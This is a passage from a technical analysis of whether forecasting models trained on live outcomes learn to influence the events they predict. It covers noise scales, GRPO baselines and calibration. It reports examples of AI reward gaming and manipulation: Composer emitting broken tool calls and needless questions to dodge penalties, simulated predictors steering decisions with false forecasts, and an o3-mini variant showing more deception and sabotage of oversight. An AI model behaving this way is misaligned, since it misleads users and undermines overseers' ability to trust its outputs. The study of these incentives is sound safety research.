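B is the number of samples in the estimate. The *noise scale* ν is the total noise variance of one sample divided by the squared length of the average gradient. The ceiling c is the cosine similarity the estimate would reach with unlimited samples, and it equals 1 if the method is correct on average.

For influence along one of d features, ν, the number of resolutions at which the noise is as large as the signal, is about 360,000 × d. With 1,000 features, ν is about 360 million, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.71. After 360,000 resolutions, the similarity is only 0.03. The 1,000 families with separate weights need the same total because they also amount to 1,000 independent directions.

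A biased method can have a ceiling below 1. Larger batches can't raise that ceiling, and they can't restore an influence term that GRPO's group average has cancelled.

The factor of d applies to the update as a whole, not to each feature. Along the influential feature, drift still overtakes wandering after about 360,000 resolutions, however large d is. *Drowning in Routine* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, defines a signal-to-noise ratio for a single parameter and a pooled ratio, which compares the length of the average gradient across all parameters with their combined noise. The pooled ratio takes d times as many resolutions to reach 1.

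A model can therefore drift toward influence while most of its movement is random. In practice, noise in the other 999 features can damage the forecasts, so a developer would have to use larger batches or take smaller steps, which also slow the drift.

If only one of the 1,000 features had a push, an analyst could find it after roughly ten times 360,000 resolutions, a smaller increase than the factor of d. The increase is needed because the largest of 1,000 estimates of pure noise is typically more than 3 standard deviations above zero, and the true feature has to stand out from it. If the push were spread over all 1,000 features in unknown proportions, the analyst would need about 1,000 times 360,000 resolutions.

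Long outputs can also add noise. Wei and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, an upper limit on the noise scale grows in proportion to the number of actions that share one final reward. For a language model, each *token* (a word or part of a word) is an action, so a forecaster that writes a long explanation takes hundreds of actions before one outcome arrives.

In a simulated pendulum task, GRPO outperformed a method that relied heavily on a learned estimate of future reward to reduce noise, even though GRPO had no such estimate. With 5 actions per attempt, it did so even in batches of 4 attempts, the smallest size tested. It needed batches of 256 with 25 actions per attempt, and about 65,000 with 200. A learned estimate would help less with votes, because their outcomes are partly chance.

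### How many directions a language model uses

A language model has billions of weights, but d could be much smaller. Before any forecasting training, the model has learned from text to sound confident or cautious, to agree or object, and to write differently about markets and medicine. Its sampled answers already vary along these features, so reinforcement learning can strengthen them directly instead of building them from scratch. The 13-parameter result of Morris and colleagues suggests that a few such directions can be enough for a large change.

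*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) gives a rough measurement of d for a narrow case. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, gradients from different wordings of the same tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 and an effective rank of about 3, meaning about three directions accounted for most of their variation. Averaging the gradients reduced their size by about 20%, so they reinforced one another much more than they cancelled. If influence gradients were similar to these, finding their direction would take about a million resolutions instead of the hundreds of millions needed with 1,000 features. But rewordings of a task are much more alike than questions about different events.

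Across tasks, gradients align less:

- **Reasoning and tool use.** *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) found that gradients for the same ability tended to align across samples, while gradients for reasoning and for using tools were nearly at right angles.
- **Different fine-tuning datasets.** *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that gradients often aligned within a dataset but were at right angles or opposed between datasets. The researchers subtracted an average gradient first. If that average covered both datasets, the subtraction removed any direction they shared and could itself have made them look opposed.
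- **Questions in one batch.** *GUPO* (2026) found pairs of questions with opposing gradients within the same reinforcement-learning batch, and linked severe conflict to less effective updates.

All of these gradients came from ordinary training tasks, which have much stronger signals than a forecast's influence. Noise also lowers measured cosine similarity. By the reasoning behind Wei and colleagues' formula, two questions with identical true gradients would have a measured similarity of about 1/(1 + ν/B), which would be close to zero for influence gradients estimated from a few thousand resolutions.

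Features can also connect tasks that look unrelated. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to exploit flawed rewards on coding tasks. Its rates of deception about tool use and sabotage of oversight also rose during this training, while both fell in a comparison model. The training directly rewarded this exploitation, whereas a habit of exaggeration would gain only a tiny average advantage from influencing an event.

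*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the noise scale in 433 training runs of image and language models. In language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters, it reached about a million tokens, and at the same loss it was roughly the same across model sizes. If every added weight had contributed noise but no signal, the largest model's noise scale would have been about 45 times the smallest's. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to d, at least in next-word prediction, where every token provides feedback.

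The noise scale is hard to measure accurately. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) estimated it for language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters by comparing gradients from batches of 1 and 64 examples, averaged over 4,096 batches. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) warns that the simplified noise scale can be orders of magnitude below the batch size at which larger batches stop being efficient. This makes it a poor guide to choosing a batch size, though it may still be a good measure of noise relative to signal.

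In reinforcement learning, noise dominates the gradient even when the task has a clear reward. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. If the gradient were pure noise, its length would shrink as one over the square root of the batch size. The length fell almost that fast from 64 to 1,024 problems per batch. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 problems reduced the length to 82% of its previous value, rather than the 71% expected from noise alone.

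Taken at face value, that last step implies a noise scale of about 30,000 responses. The influence term for the 90% bills would have a noise scale of 360,000 resolutions, 12 times as large, even though it is measured along a single known feature and the mathematics figure covers the whole gradient. A batch large enough to give a clear gradient for the main task could therefore show almost no sign of influence, even while the push adds up across batches.

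## When many forecasts concern the same outcome

A thousand families of questions can produce a thousand outcomes a day. But a popular chatbot could also give a thousand users separate forecasts about whether the same bill will pass, and all of those forecasts would share one outcome.

*Total influence*, A, is how much the event's probability changes per unit shift in all forecasts about it together. If N readers matter equally, each forecast has an influence slope of A/N. With A = 0.1 and N = 1,000, raising every forecast by 10 points makes the bill 1 point more likely to pass, while raising one forecast by 10 points adds only 0.001 points.

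### Independent and common variation

Suppose the model's average forecast is 90%, and the forecasts that users see vary around it with an exploration spread τ of 5 points. The bill responds to the average of the thousand variations. If they are independent, the high forecasts mostly offset the low ones, and the average varies by only τ/√N, or 0.16 points. The bill's probability then varies by about 0.016 points. The number of separate events needed for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 is

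n = N × q(1 − q) / (A²τ²)

With q = 0.9, that is 3.6 million events. If all the forecasts vary together, their variations don't cancel out, so the average varies by the full 5 points. N then drops out of the formula, and 3,600 events are enough.

For cases in between, let c be the share of the variance that all the forecasts have in common. Then N is replaced by 1/(c + (1 − c)/N), which is much smaller than N when N is large, even if c is small.

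| Share of variance in common | Events needed, 1,000 forecasts each | Events needed, 1 million forecasts each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.6 million | 3.6 billion |
| 1% | 328,000 | 360,000 |
| 10% | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| 100% | 3,600 | 3,600 |

A website that publishes one number for everyone is in the bottom row, and its influence slope is A. A chatbot that samples a new answer for each user is closer to the top row. Its forecasts could still vary together if it stored one answer and served it to many users. They could also vary together if its developer chose among model versions by their deployed performance, since a new version shifts everyone's forecast at once.

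Even the bottom row has 3,600 separate events. A thousand forecasts on each of four bills would give 4,000 scored forecasts but only four outcomes.

The training data for *AlphaBet* has 1,028 resolved events, most with forecasts on several dates, which makes 3,965 combinations of event and date. The model samples 16 forecasts for each combination, so one pass produces 63,440 scored forecasts from 1,028 outcomes. The paper proves that forecasts from several dates can be properly scored against one outcome, but it doesn't treat those scores as independent, and it computes confidence intervals by resampling whole events.

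The extra forecasts were still useful. Training on several dates per event lowered the multi-outcome Brier score on one test set from 0.668 with a single date to 0.626. Each date gave the model different evidence to interpret, which can teach it to forecast better even though it gets no additional outcomes to learn about influence from.

### What each forecast gets credit for

An ordinary score-function update credits each forecast with its own score. When the forecasts vary independently, the influence term for each is therefore only (A/N)(2p − 1), or 0.00008 for the bill. The accuracy term keeps its full size, so the forecasts settle at about 90.004%.

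This push is also harder to detect than the formula above suggests. That formula applies to an analyst who compares outcomes with the random part of the average forecast. A training update also contains the noise in the accuracy term, and the thousand forecasts share most of that noise because they all move down if the bill fails. Including it raises the number of events needed to detect the push from 3.6 million to about 60 million.

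A developer could instead credit every forecast with the total score of all thousand forecasts. Each forecast would then get credit for improving the other 999 scores as well as its own, which would restore the full influence term of A(2p − 1).

| Training method | Influence term | Resting forecast | Events for a ratio of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate forecasts, each credited with its own score | 0.00008 | 90.004% | about 60 million |
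| Separate forecasts, each credited with the total score | 0.08 | 95% | about 3.6 million |
| One forecast shown to everyone | 0.08 | 95% | about 3,600 |

At a forecast of 95%, the bill's probability is 90.5%, or one extra bill in 200. Crediting the total score is a poor way to train a forecaster, though. If the average forecast starts at 80%, the accuracy term reaches a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 after about 13 events with separate scores, but only after about 440,000 with the total. Showing everyone the same forecast avoids this delay, so it is the more plausible way for a model to learn from its total influence.

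Oesterheld and colleagues found a similar effect in a model of prediction markets. If each trader has little weight in the market, the equilibrium predictions are close to fixed points. A small trader gains almost nothing from exaggerating to move the event, even if the market price moves it considerably. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to a result by Hardt's team on competing firms that each have little performative power. Many forecasts from one model resemble many small traders only if the model's training credits each forecast separately.

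### Noise from other agents

Researchers in *multi-agent reinforcement learning* have studied the same problem of dividing credit. In the cooperative version, many agents act at once and share a single reward, so it is hard to tell which agent's action improved the result.

In *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) compared an agent's usual gradient estimate with one that averages over the other agents' choices. They proved that the usual estimate's extra variance is at most a constant times the number of other agents. With a *counterfactual baseline*, which subtracts the reward expected given what the other agents did, this limit no longer depends on the number of other agents.

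Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured how the variance of the usual gradient estimate grows with the number of agents. They used a congestion game simple enough that the true gradient can be calculated exactly. Each of N agents assigns one unit of demand to one of N resources, and all agents share a penalty that rises when low-capacity resources are overloaded. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, which is close to proportional growth.

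The noise also hurt performance in a harder task, in which agents assigned computing jobs to servers. With two agents, the standard methods did about as well as Yang and Liu's method. With ten, the standard methods earned average rewards of about −29, compared with −9.7 for Yang and Liu's.

In forecasting, unlike in these tasks, nearly all the noise comes from the outcome. Random variation in the thousand forecasts moves the bill's probability by only about 0.016 points, whereas the outcome has a standard deviation of 30 points. A counterfactual baseline would remove almost none of that noise, because it can't predict how the vote will turn out. The number of forecasts matters here mainly because each one has a smaller effect when there are more of them.

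Yang and Liu's solution is to give each agent guidance from a mathematical model of how its action affects the whole system. In the congestion game, the variance of this guidance leveled off at about 2. A developer could build something similar for forecasts, but it would require a model of how forecasts move events and would train the forecaster to use that model. For anyone who wants only accurate forecasts, the noise is useful because it slows learning about influence.

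### Why subtracting a group average cancels influence

GRPO compares several sampled forecasts that share an outcome. It weights the update for each forecast k in a group by

(Rₖ − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

The subtraction and the division have very different effects on a live forecaster.

Suppose a group contains forecasts of 88% and 92% for the bill, readers see one of them at random, and α is 0.01. The 92% forecast scores better by 0.008 if the bill passes, and the 88% forecast scores better by 0.072 if it fails. If the probability of passing is exactly 90%, the two forecasts have the same expected score.

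Publishing 92% raises the probability to 90.02% and gives the higher forecast an average advantage of 0.000016. Publishing 88% lowers the probability to 89.98% and gives the lower forecast the same advantage. Over many bills, these advantages cancel out. Comparing published forecasts across different bills would instead favor 92% by 0.00032.

The general reason is visible when the reward is split around the model's average forecast μ:

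Rₖ = −(Y − μ)² + 2(Y − μ)(Pₖ − μ) − (Pₖ − μ)²

The first part, −(Y − μ)², is the same for every forecast in the group, so subtracting the group average removes it completely. It is also the part that rewards influence over the outcome, because its expected value rises by 2μ − 1 per unit increase in the event's probability.

Influence can still affect the middle part, but its contribution to the update there is a product of three random variations. If the variation is symmetric, this product averages to zero. Forecasts near 90% probably vary more downward than upward, so the average may not be exactly zero. With a skewness of −1, a spread of 5 points and four forecasts per group, a rough calculation suggests that about a tenth of the influence term remains, with its sign reversed.

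The subtraction also keeps training from favoring an explanation because its wording influenced the outcome. Two explanations with the same forecast get the same score from the same outcome, so GRPO gives neither an advantage over the other, even if one of them persuaded legislators to vote for the bill.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, which covers rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as bonuses for variety. With K responses per group, the average update without the division gives a response's effect on its own reward a weight of 1 and its total effect on the others' rewards a weight of −1/(K − 1).

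In a group of four, the published forecast changes its own expected reward and those of the other three forecasts by nearly the same amount, v. The update credits it with v − (1/3)(3v), which is zero. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion for any reward that the whole group shares. They didn't test forecasts, but their formulas closely matched the final behavior in 12 training runs with a 9-billion-parameter model on other rewards.

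This is consistent with the proof in *AlphaBet* that subtracting the group average multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, for a group of G forecasts, without changing its direction. That proof assumes that the outcome is independent of the sampled forecasts. The rewards of the other forecasts in the group then don't depend on the forecast in question, so subtracting them makes no difference on average. When a forecast influences the outcome, it changes those rewards too, so subtracting them removes the credit for influence.

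A baseline from *other* questions, such as the average reward on earlier bills, leaves the influence term in place. An average over 100 different questions in a batch would remove only about 1% of it. If the developer trains on all four forecasts but publishes only one, the influence term has a quarter of its usual strength and the resting forecast is about 90.1%.

Turtel and colleagues tested both kinds of baseline on questions that had already resolved. Their version of ReMax subtracts a learned estimate of the reward, so training would let the model be rewarded for influencing outcomes if its forecasts were public. ReMax gave the most accurate model in their smaller runs. In the larger runs, combining seven sampled ReMax forecasts on each question gave a Brier score of 0.190, while GRPO without the division, which subtracts the group average, had 0.192. This small difference suggests that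 a developer training on live questions might give up little accuracy by choosing the group average.

The influence term cancels only if every forecast in the group shares one outcome. The therapy chatbots' replies did not, since each had its own rating. A developer could also undo the cancellation by accident. Gao and colleagues propose a variant, Team-GRPO, that credits each response with its full effect on the group's total reward. This works well for encouraging varied answers, but applying the same principle to live forecasts would restore the influence term at full strength.

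### A push toward extremes without influence

Dividing by the group's standard deviation creates a different problem. With only two forecasts in a group, the division removes the size of the difference between their scores and preserves only which one scored higher. The 92% forecast scores higher whenever the bill passes, which is nine times in ten. When the bill fails, it loses by nine times as much as it wins by when the bill passes, but after the division each loss counts the same as each win. The update therefore favors 92% over 88%, and would favor 96% over 92% for the same reason.

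For larger groups, *AlphaBet* gives a formula for the forecast that the divided update aims at. It divides each outcome's probability by the spread of the rewards under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. For the Brier score, small variations in the forecast produce spreads of about 2(1 − p)τ if the event happens and 2pτ if it doesn't. The formula then simplifies to

target odds = true odds × current forecast odds

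A bill with a 90% chance of passing has odds of 9 to 1. When the model forecasts 90%, the update moves the forecast toward odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%. Once the forecast reaches 98.8%, the target is 729 to 1, or 99.9%. The target rises whenever the forecast does, so the forecast keeps rising until it reaches the most extreme value available.

The influence slope α doesn't appear in this calculation, so the push is just as strong for tomorrow's rain as for an election. It doesn't average out, because it is part of the average update. It is also far easier to detect than influence. With groups of four, about one resolution is enough for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, compared with 360,000 for influence at α = 0.01.

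Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, isolated the effect using a different proper reward, the logarithmic score. In a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, a simple model could output any forecast from 1% to 99%. After training with standard GRPO, it forecast 1% for categories with true probabilities below 50% and 99% for those above. The average gap between its forecasts and the observed frequencies was 24 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points when GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

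They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict whether disabling a given gene would strongly affect a cell in real gene-editing experiments. The average gap was 29 points with the division and about 4 without it. The cells couldn't respond to the forecasts, and the training data came from finished experiments, so influence can't explain the difference.

Developers could easily miss this problem if they measured only how often the model favored the right answer. In both experiments, that accuracy was nearly the same with and without the division, because a forecast of 99% is on the same side of 50% as a forecast of 90%.

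*AlphaBet* found the same pattern in a 106-billion-parameter model that searched for news before forecasting. The division made the model's probability scores progressively worse during training, whether the reward was the Brier or the logarithmic score, while the accuracy of its top choice hardly changed. Most of the damage was to calibration rather than to the model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The main *AlphaBet* models therefore subtract the group average but don't divide.

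Turtel and colleagues made the same change after their standard GRPO model produced many forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. They explain that the division hides the large penalties for rare but confident mistakes, which a model needs in order to learn calibration. A later run used the larger dataset and added checks on the quality of the model's answers. In that run, 13.1% of forecasts were within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%, compared with 39.3% for the standard GRPO model.

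A developer whose live model starts to exaggerate can separate the two causes by repeating the training on questions that have already resolved. Only exaggeration caused by the division will reappear there. The size of the shift also helps distinguish the causes. At α = 0.01, influence moves a 90% forecast to about 90.4%, whereas the division can move it to 99% or beyond.

The direction is informative for yes-or-no questions, where self-defeating influence pushes forecasts toward 50% and the division pushes them away from it. With three or more outcomes it is less reliable, because the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another, as *AlphaBet* shows.

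## What experiments and live training systems have shown

No developer seems to have trained a forecaster on the outcomes of its own public forecasts and then checked whether the forecaster had learned to influence events. The closest evidence comes from small simulations in which the model strongly influences outcomes, from coding tools that learn from their users' reactions, and from forecasting models whose training forecasts never reached the public.

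### Two tests for a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) present two tests in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* in which a learner can improve its score either by doing its task well or by changing the conditions it will face next. They call an incentive *hidden* when the learner doesn't act on it.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and it is scored by squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error on the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is not random on the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current expected error and removes the first number's variance from the next step's error.

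The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers trained a one-parameter policy with REINFORCE to maximise only the current reward, so they wanted it to defect.

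Plain gradient learners almost never pursued the hidden incentive in either test. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs several learners in parallel and, after each interval, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With this outer loop, learners often gave up immediate reward to improve their later conditions. They did so more often in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying, and with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of copying.

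The plain learners passed because the credit condition failed. Each update used only the reward from its own step, but a move's effect on the next state changed only later rewards. That effect was not weak, since each move in the prisoner's dilemma fixes the next state with certainty. When a forecast moves the event it is scored on, its own reward includes the effect, so the tests leave open whether REINFORCE would pick up a weak influence of that kind.

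Experiments and live training systems are more informative about repeated questions. Suppose Monday's forecast makes a bill's outcome more certain, which improves the scores of both Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts. An update that scores each forecast separately credits Monday's forecast only with the improvement in its own score. A developer who compares several versions of the model and keeps the one with the best total for the week also rewards the improvement in Tuesday's score.

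Selection of this kind needs a lot of data when influence is weak. At α = 0.01, a version that publishes the highest-scoring forecast for the bills, 90.4%, beats an honest version by 0.000016 per bill. Detecting that gap with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 would take about 430 million bills per version. If the versions differ only in whether they use the persuasive phrase from the earlier example, the gap is 0.0008, and 180,000 bills per version are enough. Selection is therefore much more likely to favor persuasive wording than an exaggerated number.

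Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation when the interval was a single step, where a longer time horizon can't be the explanation. They suggested that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too, so its current reward is higher. Two further experiments separated the explanations:

- **A longer horizon.** They replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised the total reward over an interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.
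- **Correlation with past behaviour.** They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it, with no outer loop. In three of five runs the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it mostly repeated itself, cooperation usually followed cooperation, and the estimates gave the current move credit for benefits that the previous one had produced.

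The researchers tried to fix this with *context swapping*, which moves the learners among copies of the environment so that a different learner receives the benefits of each action. This brought the results on both tests close to those of the plain learners, although cooperation still reached about 20% with ten learners and one-step intervals.

Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where articles changed users' interests and their likelihood of returning. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also made it change users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests a learner has to be fairly good at the task before it can exploit the incentive.

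### A predictor that steers a decision

In another simulation, the gradient includes the model's influence from the start. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) studied models that forecast the results of several possible actions before someone chooses one. For example, a hospital might ask how likely a patient is to die with and without extra care. Suppose the true risk is 20% with care and 90% without it. The outcome without care is easier to predict, so the model scores better if the hospital withholds care. The model can cause this by forecasting a risk above 90% with care. That false forecast will never be tested, because the patient doesn't get the care.

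Hudson's simulated world has eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables that describe the situation. A randomly generated neural network sets the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favours actions with good predicted outcomes. Hudson calculated the gradient through the decision, so every update included the forecast's effect on the choice.

The models learned to steer the decision maker, and their forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate than under any other training method. Accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. The influence also compounded, because the less accurate a forecast for some action became, the more strongly the gradient pushed the models to steer the decision maker away from that action. This differs from the bills, where accuracy limits the exaggeration to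 0.4 points. A forecast about an action that nobody takes is never scored, so it behaves much like a flat direction.

This experiment shows that predictors can readily learn to influence outcomes, but the conditions were very favourable. The forecasts largely determined the decision, and a formula supplied the influence term directly. Training did not have to estimate the term from noisy outcomes, so the experiment can't show how many outcomes that would take.

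Hudson proposes scoring two or more predictors on the same outcome and subtracting from each predictor's score the average of the others' scores. If a forecast makes the outcome easier to predict, all the predictors benefit equally and the gain cancels. In the experiment, models trained this way did not learn to steer the outcome. GRPO does nearly the same thing when it subtracts the group's average score. With four forecasts, the result is exactly three quarters of Hudson's score. Developers who use GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation may therefore have adopted an incentive for honesty unintentionally, although Hudson argues that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

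The remedy assumes that the predictors know the same things. In a companion essay, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson gives the example of a competitor that knows nothing and rates all outcomes as equally likely. Subtracting its score only subtracts a constant, so the incentive to steer returns. Forecasts sampled from one model are less exposed to this problem because they come from the same knowledge.

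A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer and compared three ways of undoing it. One removed the part of the gradient that ran through the decision, which Hudson likens to training only on historical data. Another used the competitive score with two identical copies of the model and worked about as well. The third used *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to make the two copies disagree slightly. It undid the steering faster and more completely, and its advantage over removing that part of the gradient was statistically significant.

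The habit therefore doesn't disappear quickly once the incentive is removed. If a model has learned to make an action look bad, the decision maker rarely tries that action, so training produces little evidence that the forecast is wrong. Hudson suggests that small disagreements between copies help because the more accurate copy gains if the decision maker tries the action. A developer who stopped rewarding influence in a live forecaster might face a similar problem with any habit that ordinary accuracy training doesn't correct.

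Hudson found no major changes after replacing the logarithmic score with the Brier score or pretraining the models on historical data. Hudson does not report testing a weaker influence of forecasts on outcomes.

### Coding tools trained on their users

The company behind the code editor Cursor has trained models on live reactions at a much larger scale. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. They train it on programmers' reactions with a policy gradient. Releasing each new version and collecting data for the next step takes them 1.5 to 2 hours.

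They illustrate the reward with a simple example, although the actual reward also accounts for things like the size of the suggestion. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns p − 0.25 on average, so the model should make one only when p is above 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these changes imply only about 1% more accepted suggestions than before, so the model mainly learned when to show nothing.

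Here the output has a strong and direct effect on its own reward. With a 50% chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.25 higher than for showing nothing, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Four reactions are enough for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, compared with 360,000 resolutions for the bills. The result is good evidence that policy gradients work on noisy human reactions, but it doesn't show that they would reinforce weak influence.

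If each request supplied as much information as one resolved bill, Tab's traffic would provide 360,000 resolutions in about 80 seconds. It would provide the 36 million needed for α = 0.001 in a little over two hours, and the 3.6 billion needed for α = 0.0001 in nine days. The real times would be longer, because many requests don't lead to a visible suggestion. But a popular product can plausibly collect enough separate reactions to make very small effects stand out. A forecaster of public events can't do this by adding users, because forecasts made for different users would share the same outcomes.

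Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. The cycle takes about five hours. They found the objective noisy even with fresh data, and needed large batches to see progress.

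The company ran an A/B test, giving different versions of Composer to different users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. If about half of all edits had stayed before, that share rose by at least 1.1 percentage points, over ten times the effect of a 10-point change in a forecast at α = 0.01.

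Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward:

- **Broken tool calls.** Composer issues commands, or *tool calls*, to read files and run programs. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to produce a broken call when it was likely to fail at the task, which spared it the penalty. The company fixed this by counting such calls as negative examples.
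- **Unnecessary questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Left alone, this would have made the rate of editing fall steeply. The company noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

In both cases, the model's output alone determined whether a penalty applied, so the advantage was about as large as the penalty. Relative to the noise, that is hundreds of times larger than the influence of a forecast on a bill. The exploits show how quickly live training can find a flaw in a reward when exploiting it brings a large advantage.

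Jackson and colleagues argue that reward exploits are more likely to be caught in live training, because real users notice when a model stops being useful, and each attempted exploit then serves as a bug report. The argument is persuasive for a steep fall in editing but less reassuring for small shifts, because users wouldn't notice a forecast of 90.4% in place of 90%, and a monitoring chart wouldn't reveal it.

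The broken tool calls also point to a risk for live forecasting systems that discard unresolved questions. Suppose a published forecast helped delay a vote that was hard to predict, and the system then dropped the question. The model would avoid a bad score without making the outcome any more predictable. Whether training would favour such forecasts depends on how it treats the missing reward.

### A live forecasting system

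Han and colleagues' FutureWorld, the daily system described earlier, does discard unresolved questions. It gathers candidate questions from 72 websites, filters them and keeps 500 a day. Han and colleagues trained three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) for eight days and sampled four forecasts per question. Over five days of observation, they could not retrieve an answer on time for an average of 35.65% of the questions.

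If that rate held throughout, the eight days supplied about 2,600 usable resolutions from 4,000 questions. Each model made over 10,000 scored forecasts, but forecasts on the same question shared an outcome. With that many resolutions, the count formula gives the smallest influence slope that would reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1:

α = √(q(1 − q)) / (τ√n) ≈ 0.12

This uses q = 0.9 and τ = 0.05, and assumes the system published one forecast per question and credited each forecast individually. But the training loop published nothing, and GRPO's group average would have cancelled most or all of the influence term.

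Even published forecasts could not have affected the outcomes of many of the questions. One such question was whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall between 84 and 85°F on a given day. If forecasts could affect the outcomes of only a tenth of the questions, about 260 useful resolutions would remain, and the smallest detectable α among them would rise to about 0.37.

Over successive days, the models generally became more accurate and better calibrated on a fixed set of 500 test questions, with gains in most subject areas. On a separate daily benchmark with other kinds of questions, all three models beat their original versions, and some beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

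The better calibration is slightly surprising, because the division in standard GRPO pushes forecasts toward extremes. The models may have started with errors so large that the early gains outweighed this effect, or the run may have been too short for the problem to appear.

At about 320 usable resolutions a day, FutureWorld would take around three years to reach 360,000. Keeping all of the roughly 2,050 candidate questions that passed its filters each day would shorten this to nine months, but more of the questions would resemble one another.

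Other live systems avoid the influence term in different ways. Han and colleagues describe UniPat AI's Echo, which trains on a daily cycle but rewards the forecasting process according to written criteria, or *rubrics*, instead of the outcome. Influencing the event therefore earns no reward. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) explains the appeal of such rewards: real outcomes arrive late, contain noise and can reward a lucky guess. A rubric could still reward persuasive writing, but it would do so whether or not the writing affected anything.

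*When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (2026) covers forecasts of numerical series that receive feedback only when the forecast period ends. Its method explicitly assumes that the choice of forecast doesn't affect the target, and compares all the stored alternative forecasts with the same observed outcome. Even if that assumption were wrong, this comparison would not show which forecast had moved the target.

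### Training on resolved questions

Most forecasting models train on resolved questions, where α is zero. Their results show how many noisy outcomes a model needs to become more accurate, but not whether training teaches it to influence outcomes.

In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic describes training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, on about 10,000 questions. The model's score on a set of tournament questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, where 0 means always forecasting 50% and 100 means perfect foresight. Further training brought no improvement. Accuracy therefore levelled off after at most a few passes through a dataset one thirty-sixth the size needed for the influence term at α = 0.01.

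In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on only 5,120 questions. Its Brier score on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus improved from 0.247 to 0.179. They describe real-world outcomes as independent of the model, and say that feedback loops after deployment are being explored but were not part of the study.

In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), the model searched for its own evidence during training. Because the 2,113 training questions had already resolved, the researchers filtered out pages that might reveal the answers. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the model made fewer searches per question.

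The table shows the smallest α that each set of outcomes could have revealed if the forecasts had been public and individually credited. It uses the same 90% events, 5-point spread and signal-to-noise ratio of 1 as before.

| Training run | Separate outcomes | Smallest α | What improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turtel and colleagues, larger run | 110,000 | 0.018 | Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190, with seven forecasts combined |
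| Thinking Machines | about 10,000 | 0.06 | Tournament score from 38.6 to 45.8 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | 0.084 | Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 |
| Han and colleagues | about 2,600 | 0.12 | Accuracy, Brier score and calibration |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | 0.13 | Calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 |

Even if their forecasts had been live, none of these runs would have had enough outcomes to detect an α of 0.01. Developers can't make up for the shortage by reusing questions, because a repeated question adds no new evidence about how the world responds to a forecast. Turtel and colleagues also found that repeated exposure led to severe overfitting, as the model learned the answers.

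However, training on resolved questions doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore its influence on outcomes after release. Hudson lists generalisation from historical data as one way steering could arise without a gradient that rewards it. A model might learn to pursue good scores in general, and do the same when its forecasts can affect their outcomes.

### Varying the strength of influence

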